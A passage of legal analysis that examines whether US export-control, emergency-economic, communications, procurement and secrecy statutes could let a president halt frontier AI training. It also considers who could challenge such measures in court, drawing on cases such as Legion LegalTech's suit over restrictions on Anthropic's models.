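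A developer would quote the bill's sponsor, Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, who said in the floor debate that under current law "physical export controls do not apply to remote access of items" (Congressional Record, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). Gabe Amo, a Rhode Island Democrat, made the weaker claim that the law does not "explicitly" cover such access. The government could use Amo's wording to argue that the bill only clarifies a power BIS already has.

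These speeches are weak evidence of what Congress meant by "export" in 2018, for the same reasons that courts distrust other failed proposals, but they show that legislators from both parties shared BIS's earlier understanding. The bill's text may be more useful to a challenger, because it changes dozens of clauses to list remote access separately from exports. Two weeks after the Anthropic letter, two representatives introduced a bill on reporting suspicious cloud customers, and members were still describing remote access as a gap, according to *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026).

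If the Senate passed the bill, letters like Lutnick's would be much easier to defend, including against foreign users inside the United States. But the bill would do little to support the example order's domestic ban, because it covers access by foreign persons. An American company could still train a model with American staff.

### Legion LegalTech v. United States

The only known lawsuit against the June order came from Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer in San Jose, California, that sells drafting and case-management tools to lawyers. The company built its platform on Anthropic's models, and its developers include Canadians working in Canada. It sued the federal government in Washington on 23 June, while both models were offline.

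MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026) reports that Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and argued that the order exceeded the government's powers under ECRA and IEEPA. Legion also argued that the models and their outputs are "informational materials", which IEEPA exempts from its sanctions powers. This argument matters under ECRA too, because Section 4817 bars the department from applying that section to technology covered by the same exemption.

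Legion LegalTech described the harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential" in its complaint, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Legion asked the court to cancel the order and planned to request a preliminary injunction to stop enforcement during the case. Anthropic did not join the suit.

The government lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, and Legion dropped the case. *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from the company's law firm, Spencer Fane, reports the dismissal but describes no ruling on the order. Lutnick's reading of "export" therefore remains untested, and the government can use it again. Whether a customer like Legion could have continued the case is a separate question about who may sue.

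### What the example order's letters could stop

The effect of the letters would depend on the activity.

| Activity | Could an export letter stop it? |
|---|---|
| Sending weights to a data centre abroad | Yes |
| Giving weights or secret training code to foreign staff in the United States | Probably |
| Letting foreign customers use a model hosted in the United States | Doubtful under current law |
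| Moving weights between two American data centres | No |
| Training a model in the United States with American staff | No |

The restriction on foreign staff comes closer to stopping training than anything else in these letters. Unless it obtained licences, a developer would have to keep unpublished training methods, source code and weights from every employee who was neither a citizen nor a permanent resident. Losing those employees could delay a large training run, depending on how much of the team they made up. Rozenshtein warns that such a control could exclude the researchers needed to fix a model's flaws and would make it very hard for American companies to hire foreign experts. But a developer with enough remaining staff could reorganize the project and continue training.

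Another gap is that the regulations don't cover software or technology that its owner makes available to the public without restrictions. A developer that let anyone download its weights could argue that they were no longer subject to the letter. Anthropic would have had more trouble using this exception for Fable 5, because millions of people could use the model but none could download it. A halt based on export law would therefore have the least effect on openly published models, which are also the hardest to withdraw.

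Under ECRA, an "in-country transfer" is a change of user or use within a foreign country, so the term does not cover the Texas company's training run. A "reexport" is a shipment from one foreign country to another, so BIS could not use its authority over reexports to stop the company from importing chips made in Taiwan.

The government's strongest statutory basis for a domestic ban is a separate clause of ECRA that covers the activities of "United States persons, wherever located". The clause doesn't require an export, but the activity must relate to specific subjects, such as nuclear explosives, missiles, chemical or biological weapons, or foreign military and intelligence services. BIS might use it against an American who trained a model to design a pathogen for a weapon. Training a general model for ordinary customers is too remote from those subjects, even if someone could later misuse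 the model.

Officials might also argue that spies could steal any powerful model, so training one creates a risk of export. That would be a good reason to require better security, but if it also justified forbidding training, BIS could ban research on any technology a foreign government might want to steal. Congress also stated in ECRA that the country's security depends on American leadership in science and technology, which is hard to reconcile with a power to stop domestic research.

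### Export letters and the major questions doctrine

The government is least vulnerable to the major questions doctrine where the letters restrict weights and training code. Even if a judge considered such a restriction a major question, Congress clearly authorized controls on releasing technology to foreign persons.

A worldwide ban on remote use would be harder to defend. It could cut off every foreign customer of the leading American developers, and before June the government had never used export law to control access to an AI model. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reported that Lutnick had expanded laws on technology transfers to cover mere use. BIS's advisory opinions would also weaken the government's case, much as the FDA's long denial of authority over tobacco did in *Brown & Williamson*. The comparison isn't exact, because BIS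 was advising companies about cloud services, while the FDA was telling Congress about its own powers.

The government would still have a better chance with export controls than with the DPA. BIS has long decided which technology foreigners may have, and ECRA is expressly about national security and foreign policy, so Kavanaugh's proposed exception to the doctrine would fit it well. A letter about one model with a demonstrated flaw would also look more like ordinary administration than letters to every frontier developer for a year.

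Even if the exception applied, the government would have to persuade the court that a foreigner who reads a model's answer has received an export, which would contradict 17 years of the government's own advice about remote services. The doctrine would hardly matter for the domestic training ban, because the government would probably lose on an ordinary reading of ECRA.

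## Emergency economic powers and other older statutes

Export law applies only if a foreigner receives something. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 is broader, covering almost any transaction in which a foreigner has an interest. The example order uses IEEPA to cut off foreign money and supplies for large training runs.

### How IEEPA works

A president who uses IEEPA takes three steps:

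1. The president identifies an unusual and extraordinary threat to national security, foreign policy or the economy, with all or a substantial part of its source outside the United States.
2. The president declares a national emergency over that threat and immediately reports to Congress on why the measures are necessary and which countries they target. Further reports follow every six months.
3. The president, or a department acting for the president, restricts transactions. The main clause, in the U.S. Code's *Presidential authorities*, covers the use, transfer or import of "any property in which any foreign country or a national thereof has any interest".

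Since 2001 the president has also been able to freeze such property while officials investigate. A company that breaks the rules risks a civil penalty of $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The maximum criminal penalty is a $1 million fine and 20 years in prison, according to *Order granting PI* (2025), a ruling by a federal court in Maine in a case about sanctions on the International Criminal Court.

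Presidents use IEEPA often, mostly for sanctions. LawAI reports that it was the sole or main statute behind 65 of 71 emergencies declared since 1976. Biden's 2023 order on AI relied on it too. Under that order, the Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers whose purchases could let them train a model useful for cyberattacks. The proposal fit IEEPA well because it concerned foreign customers and rested on a 2015 emergency over foreign hacking.

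A halt on American training fits the statute less well, because an accident with a model built in Texas is not a foreign threat. The president could instead declare an emergency over foreign spies who steal models. Judges seldom question such declarations, but they check whether the measures stay within the statute. Under Section 1701, the president may use the powers only to "deal with" the declared threat and not "for any other purpose". In May 2025 the Court of International Trade ruled that Trump's drug-related tariffs failed this test because they only created bargaining leverage. The Supreme Court later struck the tariffs down without deciding that point.

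A ban on training would be open to the same objection, because a risk of theft justifies better security more easily than a halt.

### Why a ban fits the text better than a tariff

Trump lost the tariff case because none of the powers listed in the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) covers raising revenue. A ban on superintelligence work avoids that problem, since the statute expressly lets the president "prevent or prohibit". It also lists "use" among the things the president may prohibit, and a training run uses chips.

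The difficulty is that IEEPA requires a foreign interest. In the tariff case, the U.S. Supreme Court connected the statute's verbs to sanctioning foreigners or controlling Americans engaged in foreign commerce. The Texas company that trains on its own machines with American money is neither foreign nor engaged in foreign commerce. Its chips may have come from Taiwan, but a manufacturer normally keeps no interest in a chip once it has sold it and been paid.

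Government lawyers would look for a foreign interest elsewhere in the company's affairs. Courts have read "any interest" broadly. In *Global Relief Foundation v. O'Neill* (2002), the Seventh Circuit let the government freeze an Illinois charity's assets because foreigners could have a beneficial interest in them without holding legal title. If a foreign bank held a lien on the Texas data centre, the president could therefore claim the power to forbid the centre's use. The company could avoid this by refinancing with an American bank, but it would have to do so before the order was issued, because the order could also forbid repaying the foreign lender without a licence.

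A judge might accept that argument for a data centre that a foreign company owns or leases to the developer. A small foreign loan would be a much weaker basis for stopping an American company's research, especially under the major questions doctrine.

### Foreign investors and imported chips

IEEPA clearly lets the president forbid new foreign investment in a developer. SoftBank, a Japanese company, is one of OpenAI's largest investors, so such a ban could make a large training run harder to finance. But American investors could replace the money, and the developer could still train with money it already has.

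The government could also claim that it can control everything the developer owns because the developer has foreign shareholders. That claim is weak if those shareholders hold only a minority stake. The Supreme Court held in *Dole Food v. Patrickson* (2003) that owning a company's shares does not by itself mean owning its assets. In its sanctions practice, Treasury treats a company as automatically blocked only if sanctioned persons together own at least half of it.

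Imported chips give the president more control over future training. IEEPA works through licences, so the Commerce Department could let Nvidia buy chips from its Taiwanese manufacturer only if the eventual owners promised not to use them in runs above the threshold. The government would have a good textual argument because the purchase involves a foreign seller. The condition would not cover chips developers had already installed, which would be enough for many runs above 10²⁶ operations.

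### How the 2020 TikTok bans failed

To restrict service to foreign customers, the government would not have to prove that a Canadian who uses a chatbot has received an export, because IEEPA covers transactions. But the statute gives the president no power to regulate, "directly or indirectly", the import or export of "information or informational materials". Congress added this exception in 1988, after officials had seized magazines and books from embargoed countries. In 1994 it extended the exception to materials in any format or medium.

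Trump ran into the exception when he tried to ban TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app with more than 100 million American users. In August 2020 he cited the risk that China would use the app to collect Americans' data and spread propaganda. The Commerce Department then barred app stores from distributing TikTok after 27 September and companies from providing hosting and other internet services to it after 12 November. Officials argued that they were regulating only business transactions and had left users free to exchange videos.

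In *TikTok Inc. v. Trump* (2020), Judge Carl Nichols of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia blocked the app-store ban on the day it was due to start. He found that the users' videos and photographs were informational materials and that TikTok was a medium for transmitting them. On 30 October, in *Marland v. Trump* (2020), a suit by three people who earned money from their videos, Judge Wendy Beetlestone of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania blocked all the prohibitions. The government complained that such a ruling would create an "IEEPA-free zone", and she replied that Congress had created that zone itself.

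The two judges used different tests. Beetlestone asked what effect the ban would have on the exchange of information. In a second opinion in December for the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, Nichols asked what the government was trying to control. He distinguished the TikTok ban from the rules in *Walsh v. Brady* (1991), which kept a businessman from travelling to Cuba to arrange purchases of political posters. The government had adopted those rules to deprive Cuba of hard currency, so the burden on posters was incidental. In TikTok's case, officials had written that they wanted to stop data, including "text, images, video, and audio", from reaching China.

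No appeals court resolved the difference. On appeal, the government argued that it had targeted data such as users' locations and browsing histories, not their videos (Jeydel and Egan, 2021, *An “IEEPA-Free Zone” for TikTok and other Chinese Mobile Applications?*). Biden withdrew the TikTok order in June 2021. In 2024, Congress passed a law that expressly targeted TikTok, and the Supreme Court upheld it against a free speech challenge in January 2025.

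### Whether the exception protects AI models

Under Nichols's test, the outcome for foreign customers would depend on the government's reasons. If officials cut off foreign subscriptions because they feared the content of the models' answers, they would be targeting those answers, and the exception would probably apply. If officials wanted to deprive developers of money for training, they could compare the measure to the Cuban travel rules. The comparison is imperfect, because people could still import posters by other means under the travel rules, while a ban on subscriptions would stop the service itself.

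Beetlestone's test favors the developer, since cutting off millions of users would stop a great deal of text from crossing borders. But she also accepted an earlier distinction between mass-produced materials, which the exception protects, and materials custom-made for one buyer, which the government may regulate. Because a chatbot writes each answer for one user, the government could argue that its answers are custom-made. The developer would reply that Congress wanted to protect the wide exchange of information, however a service produces it.

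Openly published weights fit the category of mass-produced materials better, because everyone downloads the same file. But people cannot read weights, and LawAI considers it unsettled whether IEEPA's exceptions cover sending them abroad. The statute also excludes some controlled exports from the exception, but it identifies them by citing two sections of an export law that Congress repealed in 2018.

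A second exception, for personal communications that transfer nothing of value, would help developers less, since chatbot subscribers pay the company that answers them. Nichols applied the exception to TikTok because its users mostly sent one another videos for free.

### Closing communications facilities under section 606

Section 606 of the Communications Act of 1934 is sometimes called an internet "kill switch". According to the U.S. Code, it contains two powers to close facilities:

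- Subsection (c) applies in any proclaimed national emergency. It covers radio stations and devices that emit electromagnetic radiation at certain frequencies and are "suitable for use as a navigational aid beyond five miles".
- Subsection (d) covers facilities for wire communication, but the president must first proclaim a war or a threat of war involving the United States.

The phrase about navigation in subsection (c) makes it implausible that the definition of "device" covers most data-centre equipment. LawAI notes that the definition could arguably extend that far, and computer chips do emit radiation within the listed frequencies. But Congress added the phrase in 1951 so that the president could silence transmitters that might guide an enemy, and an aircraft could not navigate by a server's stray emissions from five miles away.

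Subsection (d) more plausibly covers the cables that connect a data centre to its customers. Closing them would disrupt the sale of existing models, but a developer could keep training on linked machines inside the building. A president would also need a real threat of war. CERL's *How terminological ambiguities in Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934*, which uses the section's current number within the act, cites early rulings that left such judgments to the president. In *Dakota Central Telephone v. South Dakota* (1919), for instance, the Supreme Court refused to examine whether wartime conditions justified taking over the telephone system.

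Presidents have used these powers only around the world wars. Opderbeck writes in *Does the Communications Act of 1934 contain a hidden Internet kill switch?* that President Woodrow Wilson used an earlier law to place all radio stations under the Navy during the First World War. LawAI says subsection (c) has never been used, although the U.S. Code lists a December 1941 order by President Franklin Roosevelt on the control of radio stations. Reason, a libertarian magazine, says that month was the closest the country came to a takeover under the section. According to a report to Congress, the earlier wartime power over wire systems had lapsed, and Congress added subsection (d) in January 1942.

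The best evidence against using section 606 for a halt comes from a Senate committee that wanted stronger emergency powers. Opderbeck recounts that in 2010 the committee believed the president could shut down a communications network, but doubted that the president could direct a company outside the communications sector, such as a power plant, to protect its computers. A developer training a model is more like the power plant than the network.

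### Conditions on federal contractors

The procurement law of 1949, which is meant to give the government an "economical and efficient" purchasing system, lets the president issue policies and directives that he considers necessary to carry it out. Presidents have used it to impose conditions on contractors that Congress never mentioned. In *AFL-CIO v. Kahn* (1979), the D.C. Circuit upheld President Jimmy Carter's use of it to hold down contractors' wages and prices, requiring only a close enough connection between the condition and efficient purchasing.

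Courts became stricter when they reviewed Biden's vaccine mandate for contractors' workers. The government argued that healthy workers miss fewer days and so make contractors more efficient. In *Kentucky v. Biden* (2023), the Sixth Circuit answered that the law is about the efficiency of the government's purchasing, not that of its contractors. In *Louisiana v. Biden*, the Fifth Circuit objected that the government's theory would let a president order contractors' workers to lose weight. The Ninth Circuit upheld the mandate but later vacated its ruling. Appeals courts have since also disagreed about a minimum wage for contractors' workers.

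For AI, a purchasing condition is easiest to defend in court when it concerns the product the agency is buying. The government could refuse to buy a model without safety tests, because an unreliable model is a bad purchase. It would be much harder to justify refusing to deal with a company because it is training another model for private customers, since pausing that training doesn't make the government's existing subscription cheaper or better.

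LawAI suggests a wider condition that would bar contractors from doing business with companies that ignore the government's AI rules. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all sell cloud services to the government, so they might have to stop renting machines to a developer that trains above the threshold. LawAI calls this novel and aggressive but thinks it would probably survive in court. That seems too optimistic after the vaccine rulings, because the condition would control private dealings that have little to do with any federal purchase. The condition would also not reach a developer that owns its machines and sells nothing to the government.

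### Secrecy rules for atomic weapons and inventions

Two Cold War laws let the government suppress private technical knowledge. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, "restricted data" includes all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, unless the government has declassified it. Lawyers call such data "born secret" because the restriction can apply even to information that a private person worked out without government help. The attorney general can ask a court to stop its disclosure.

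In *United States v. Progressive* (1979), a federal judge barred a magazine from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer had relied on public sources and interviews. The government dropped the case after other publications printed similar information, so no appeals court decided whether the "born secret" rule is constitutional.

The government could use the act against a model that gives users restricted weapon designs, or against publishing weights from which people could extract such designs. But most of what a general model learns has nothing to do with atomic weapons. The act restricts the handling and disclosure of particular data, and it does not forbid a computation because the result might include such data. A developer could also remove weapons material from its training data or block dangerous answers.

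The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 has even less to do with training. If a defense agency concludes that publishing a patent application would harm national security, the patent commissioner must withhold the patent and order the applicant to keep the invention secret. An order lasts up to a year, and the government can renew it. Applicants may claim compensation for losses. About 6,000 orders have been in force in recent years. In 1978 officials imposed secrecy orders on a university researcher's encryption device and a private group's voice scrambler, then withdrew both after public protests.

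An AI developer could avoid the act by not applying for a patent, and many already protect their training methods as trade secrets. Even if a developer did apply, a secrecy order would forbid it to disclose the method but would still let it use the method privately to train a larger model.

| Statute | What it could stop | What it requires | Main weakness for a halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEPA | Foreign investment, chip purchases and some foreign sales | A declared emergency over a largely foreign threat, and a foreign interest in the property | Does not cover purely domestic training |
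| Communications Act, section 606 | Radio stations and, in war or under threat of war, wire facilities | A presidential proclamation | Covers communications, not computing |
| Procurement law of 1949 | Federal purchases from developers that break the conditions | A connection to economical and efficient purchasing | Developers can give up federal contracts |
| Atomic Energy Act | Disclosure of atomic weapons data by a model or in its weights | Restricted data | Does not cover AI training in general |
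| Invention Secrecy Act | Disclosure of an invention in a patent application | A patent application and a finding of harm to security | Developers need not apply, and may still use the invention |

### Whether partial powers can add up to a halt

A president could combine several of these statutes with export controls and priority orders under the Defense Production Act. The government could restrict foreign investment under IEEPA, keep unpublished training code from foreign staff, buy computing time for defense work and refuse to purchase untested models. No general rule limits a president to one statute at a time, so if each measure met the terms of its own statute, the government would have a strong argument that using them together was also lawful.

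Together, these statutes would put severe pressure on many frontier developers. Most have foreign customers and employees, and many rent machines from companies that work for the government. Some might agree to a pause in return for licences. But each statute applies only where there is a particular link, such as a foreign interest or a federal contract. The Texas company has none of these links, so it could continue its run.

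To cover that company, government lawyers would have to argue that the statutes together imply a power that none of them grants. They would rely on *Dames & Moore v. Regan*, the case about claims against Iran. The Supreme Court treated IEEPA and an 1868 law on hostages as signs that Congress accepted broad presidential action in such a crisis, although neither law authorized suspending the claims. The government could similarly present defense, export and emergency statutes as evidence that Congress wants presidents to control dangerous technology.

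A developer would answer that *Dames & Moore* also depended on a long practice of presidents settling claims against foreign governments, and that there is no similar practice of stopping research. In the tariff case, the Supreme Court described *Dames & Moore* as exceedingly narrow. The government's argument also resembles Chief Justice Vinson's dissent in the steel seizure case, which relied on the many defense laws that Congress had passed. Under the major questions doctrine, several unclear statutes would be a poor substitute for one clear authorization. The developer probably has the stronger argument, because the limits in the separate statutes show how much power Congress chose to grant.

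Even the narrower programme, in which every measure stays within its own statute, could be challenged over its purpose. Suppose the president's order declared an emergency over foreign espionage, but internal memos showed that officials chose the investment and chip restrictions to stop American companies from training AI models. A developer could then argue that the government was using IEEPA for a purpose other than the declared emergency, even though each restriction covered only foreign transactions.

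## Who can sue and on what legal ground

To make any of these arguments in court, a challenger needs a cause of action, meaning a legal right to bring the claim, and an injury that a judge can remedy. The Congressional Research Service's *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action* adds that a suit under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) must challenge a final agency action that no other statute shields from review. The statutes behind the example order differ in whether they shield actions from review, so a company could have a good case against one part of the order and almost none against another.

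### Suing the agency instead of the president

The APA does not cover the president. In *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992), Massachusetts had lost a House seat because of how the Commerce Department counted federal employees overseas. The Supreme Court held that the state could not use the APA, because the count had no legal effect until the president sent the figures to Congress, and the president is not an agency. In *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), the Court likewise rejected a suit over the closure of the Philadelphia Naval Shipyard, because officials had drawn up the list of bases but only the president could approve it.

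In both cases the president acted last, whereas under the example order the president acts first and companies have nothing to obey until the Commerce Department issues its directives and letters. Those documents would count as final under *Bennett v. Spear* (1997) because they complete the department's decision and have legal consequences. A developer would therefore sue the department and its secretary. According to Lawfare's *NRC v. Texas and Nonstatutory Review of Executive Action*, any injunction would probably have to be directed at officials like the secretary anyway, because the Supreme Court has strongly indicated that courts may not directly enjoin a president.

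The government might answer that the Defense Production Act (DPA) gives its powers to the president, so an official who uses them is only acting on the president's behalf. Some district judges have accepted that argument for other delegated powers. But in *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich* (1996), the D.C. Circuit doubted that regulations are exempt from APA review merely because they carry out an executive order.

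A careful challenger would also bring an ultra vires claim, which does not rely on the APA and alleges that an official acted entirely outside their legal powers. In February 2026 a judge refused to stop Trump's White House ballroom partly because the preservation group suing had not brought such a claim. Just Security's *Challenging Toxic Air Exemptions* (2026) lists the ballroom among the projects courts have since declared unlawful on that ground.

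### What the DPA and ECRA remove from the APA

Sections 551 to 559 of Title 5 govern how agencies make rules and decide cases, and sections 701 to 706 govern how courts review those rules and decisions.

The DPA removes only the first group. 50 U.S.C. § 4559, *Public participation in rulemaking*, exempts "any regulation" issued under the act from Sections 551 to 559. Instead, the department must publish its regulations and accept comments for at least 30 days. If urgent and compelling circumstances make that impracticable, an official may issue a temporary regulation first, but must publish the reasons and accept comments before the regulation becomes final. The Commerce Department would need this exception to amend within days its shortage requirement for allocations.

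Section 4559 does not mention Sections 701 to 706, so ordinary court review remains available. Until 1992 the exemption was much wider and excluded all "functions exercised" under the DPA from every part of the APA except its rules on public information. The government could argue that the exemption also blocks review because the review sections borrow their definition of "agency action" from Section 551. That argument is weak because Congress removes review expressly when it wants to.

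In the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), Congress exempted functions exercised under the export control provisions from the Administrative Procedure Act (5 U.S.C. §§ 551, 553 to 559, and 701 to 706). The exemption, in 50 U.S.C. § 4821, has two exceptions, both for proceedings to impose penalties.

IEEPA has no comparable exemption from court review. Judge Carl Nichols reviewed the TikTok bans under the APA, for instance.

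| Target of the suit | APA review in court? | Main ground of suit |
|---|---|---|
| The president's order itself | No | Ultra vires or constitutional claim |
| DPA allocation directives | Yes | APA claim that the department exceeded the statute or acted arbitrarily |
| ECRA "is informed" letters | No, except in some penalty cases | Ultra vires or constitutional claim |
| IEEPA restrictions issued by a department | Yes | APA claim |

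A developer fighting the domestic training ban could therefore use the whole APA. The judge would decide independently what "allocate" means, as *Loper Bright* requires, and would examine the department's reasoning. The judge might also order vacatur, which cancels an agency action for everyone.

The government could best avoid this by relying on *Webster v. Doe* (1988). A CIA employee challenged his dismissal under a law that let the agency's director dismiss any employee whenever the director "shall deem" it necessary or advisable in the interests of the United States. The Supreme Court held that this wording gave judges no standard to apply, so the employee could not use the APA to enforce that law, though he could still bring constitutional claims. The DPA's allocation clause also uses the words "shall deem." *Webster* would protect the president's judgment that an allocation is needed,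 but a court could still decide whether the measure is an allocation.

### The ultra vires claim against an export letter

Courts allowed ultra vires claims long before Congress passed the APA. In *American School of Magnetic Healing v. McAnnulty* (1902), the Supreme Court let a school that taught mental healing sue a postmaster who had withheld its mail. The modern test comes from *Leedom v. Kyne* (1958), in which the National Labor Relations Board had put professional employees in a bargaining unit with other workers without giving the professionals the vote that the statute required.

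The Supreme Court's *NRC v. Texas* (2025) kept that test very narrow, quoting a lower court's description of such a claim as "essentially a Hail Mary pass". Texas and a private company had argued that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had no power to license a storage site for spent nuclear fuel. The Court said this was an ordinary dispute over statutory authority, presented as if it met the test. A plaintiff must show that the agency acted entirely beyond its powers and contrary to a specific prohibition in a statute. The claim also fails if another law provides an adequate route to court or rules out all other routes.

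Two rulings apply this test to export controls. In the D.C. Circuit's *Federal Express Corporation v. United States Department of Commerce* (2022), FedEx challenged the department's practice of fining carriers that did not know a shipment was illegal. The court held that ECRA blocks APA suits but not ultra vires claims. It ruled against FedEx, requiring proof that the agency had "plainly and openly crossed" a line Congress had drawn and deferring further to the government on national security.

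In the D.C. Circuit's *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese textile company challenged its place on a list of restricted buyers. The Commerce Department had listed it over forced labor, but the clause creating the list refers to a policy on weapons, terrorism and similar threats, not human rights. The court relied on a catch-all clause, which allows any other action that is necessary to carry out the export provisions and that the law does not otherwise prohibit.

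Both decisions would hurt a challenge to a letter like the one Anthropic received in June. A customer might persuade the judge that, under the best interpretation of ECRA, reading a model's answer is not an export, and still lose because no clause specifically forbids the department to treat it as one. A complaint that the letter misused the regulation on military-intelligence users would face another obstacle, because the D.C. Circuit doubted that an agency's violation of its own regulations can support an ultra vires claim. The court also gave no weight to a pending bill that would have added human rights to the list's criteria, so the Remote Access Security Act would probably not help a challenger either.

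In the two rulings, which came before *Loper Bright*, judges described the ultra vires test as even harder on challengers than Chevron. Even without Section 706, judges would probably decide for themselves what "export" means. But the Supreme Court restated the strict test a year after *Loper Bright*, so judges would block a letter only if the department's error were plain. A developer could argue that the extra deference on national security conflicts with *Loper Bright*, and the Supreme Court hasn't settled the question.

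Vacatur is probably unavailable against the letters, because its usual basis is Section 706. A winning plaintiff would seek an injunction or a declaration instead.

This protection from review could tempt a president to put more of the halt into export letters. If a letter forbade purely domestic training, a developer would argue that ECRA does not cover such training, and the government would cite the catch-all clause. The developer should win on the meaning of the statute, but it would still have to identify a specific prohibition that the letter violated. It might therefore lose against an export letter even though it could defeat the same ban in a DPA directive.

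### Challenging the president's order directly

The tariff plaintiffs avoided much of this difficulty. Congress had told the Court of International Trade to use Section 706 in such cases but had not said how to review presidential acts. According to Lawfare, the court held that it could still review constitutional questions, the limits of a president's statutory authority and compliance with required procedures. The government did not dispute the court's power to review the president. The Supreme Court then asked what IEEPA authorized, without requiring the businesses to point to a specific prohibition on tariffs. Because nobody contested the standard of review, the case only modestly supports using an easier test elsewhere.

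The trade court would not hear a suit over domestic training. But a challenge to limits on chip imports might have to go there, because that court has exclusive jurisdiction over import embargoes.

Lawfare argues that judges have long been more willing to review presidents than agencies that Congress has shielded from review. ACLU DC (2026), in a brief about federal workers' bargaining rights, argues that the strict test applies only where a statute limits review, and that the court otherwise asks whether the law authorized the act. That argument would help a challenge to the training ban, because the DPA does not limit review. But in another dispute over federal unions, the D.C. Circuit (2025) issued an order applying the limits from *NRC v. Texas* to a claim against the president.

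The Justice Department goes further, arguing in cases about air pollution exemptions that courts cannot question a president's formal finding that a statute's conditions are met. A Just Security article, whose author is suing over those exemptions, counters with *Trump v. Cook*, a recent Supreme Court decision on removing officials. It held that the president may not make a decision "for any reason, or no reason" just because only he can make it. The article counts 176 cases with ultra vires claims by the end of July, and cites wins against the National Guard's deployment to Chicago and a $100,000 visa fee. Appeals courts have also overturned such wins. In *Sustainability Inst. v. Trump*, the Fourth Circuit vacated an injunction based on ultra vires claims over frozen grants, along with one based on the APA.

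A developer might prefer to argue that the order, like the steel seizure, takes over Congress's lawmaking power. That argument could fail in federal court in Washington, D.C. In *Global Health Council v. Trump* (2025), a case about withheld foreign aid, the D.C. Circuit held that plaintiffs may not bring a separate constitutional claim when both the alleged violation and the power the government cites are statutory. The court relied on *Dalton* and distinguished the steel case because the president there had claimed no statutory authority. The president in the example order does claim it.

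Jacobi and Monast (2025) object in *Unlawful but Unreviewable* that *Dalton* involved a law that put no limits on the president's discretion. They warn that the panel's reading lets the government defeat a constitutional claim by pointing to almost any statute. The court later vacated one of the three rulings they criticize, according to Public Citizen (2026). In the same case, the Constitutional Accountability Center (2026) asked the court to narrow or overrule *Global Health Council*. The Ninth Circuit already reads *Dalton* less broadly, which gives developers based in California a reason to sue there. *Dalton* would not block a claim that does not depend on a statutory violation, such as one based on free speech or the nondelegation doctrine.

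### What each plaintiff would have to show

Every plaintiff also needs standing, which requires an actual or imminent injury that the challenged measure causes and that a court order would probably remedy.

A developer subject to the ban could prove standing most easily. It could submit its training schedule and its contracts for chips and power as evidence of a planned run. It would not have to start the run before suing, because courts accept a credible threat of prosecution as an injury. A developer with no plan to exceed the threshold within twelve months would probably lack standing to challenge the training ban.

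The allocation directives also bind cloud companies, so a cloud company could sue over lost bookings. They don't bind chip makers, so a chip maker would have to prove lost sales. It could cite *Diamond Alternative Energy v. EPA* (2025), in which the Supreme Court let fuel producers challenge California's car emission rules because selling more electric cars predictably means selling less fuel. But Nvidia would have trouble showing a loss if other buyers were waiting for every chip it could supply.

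Legion LegalTech, a software company that sued over the June letter, shows what a customer can prove. The letter was addressed to Anthropic, but its restriction covered Legion's Canadian developers, who lost a tool their work depended on. The Next Web quotes Legion's complaint that competitive ground "cannot be regained after the fact". The letter did not require Anthropic to cut off Legion's American staff, so the government could have blamed Anthropic for that. But courts accept injuries that result from another company's predictable response to a government order. Anthropic restored Fable 5 the day after the controls ended, which suggests that a court order lifting them would also have helped Legion.

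Legion might have been able to continue its suit even after the government gave in. Under *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the government cannot end a suit by dropping the disputed measure unless it shows that it is unlikely to impose the measure again. The government would have had difficulty showing this, because the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security told Congress in July that the bureau still had such tools.

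A customer suing over a ban on training would be in a weaker position, because the model does not exist yet, it might disappoint, and the developer might never sell it to that customer.

Investors usually cannot sue over harm to a company, because the company can bring that claim itself. If IEEPA restrictions stopped a foreign fund from buying shares, the fund would have its own injury, at least where it had a deal ready to sign.

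States also need a loss of their own. In *Biden v. Nebraska*, Missouri had standing because cancelling student loans would have cost a state-created loan servicer about $44 million a year in fees. California could point to lower tax receipts from AI companies, but in *United States v. Texas* (2023) the Supreme Court was wary of suits based on the indirect effects of federal policy on state budgets. A state university with a firm plan for a training run above the threshold would be a better plaintiff, though it is unclear whether any could afford such a run.

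A trade association can sue for its members if at least one of them has standing, the case fits the association's purpose, and the members need not take part individually. Developers could therefore share the cost and political risk of suing. Under *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), an advocacy group without an affected member would not have standing merely because it spent money opposing the halt.

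### A halt by request

All these plaintiffs need a government act to challenge, and a president might avoid one by asking a few chief executives to pause. A request like the one that led OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 in June 2026 imposes no legal duty, so it is probably not a final agency action.

A developer might be able to bring an ultra vires claim, which argues that the government exceeded its legal authority, before an executive action is final. Lipshutz (2026) explains in *Bypassing Agency Adjudication* that parties may sue at that stage, although courts traditionally required a clear violation of law and no adequate remedy within the agency. A request that a company wait is not clearly unlawful, but a threat to use a power the government lacks comes closer. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce companies into punishing or suppressing someone else's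 speech. A developer might argue that this rule extends to pressure not to publish a model, but nobody knows whether it would cover pressure not to train one.

A developer that agrees to pause is unlikely to sue, and others would struggle to sue in its place. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), social media users lacked standing to challenge federal pressure on platforms because they could not show that it caused the platforms to remove their posts. An OpenAI customer would similarly have to prove that the company would have released GPT-5.6 more widely without the government's request. Even if a court forbade further requests, OpenAI could still hold the model back.

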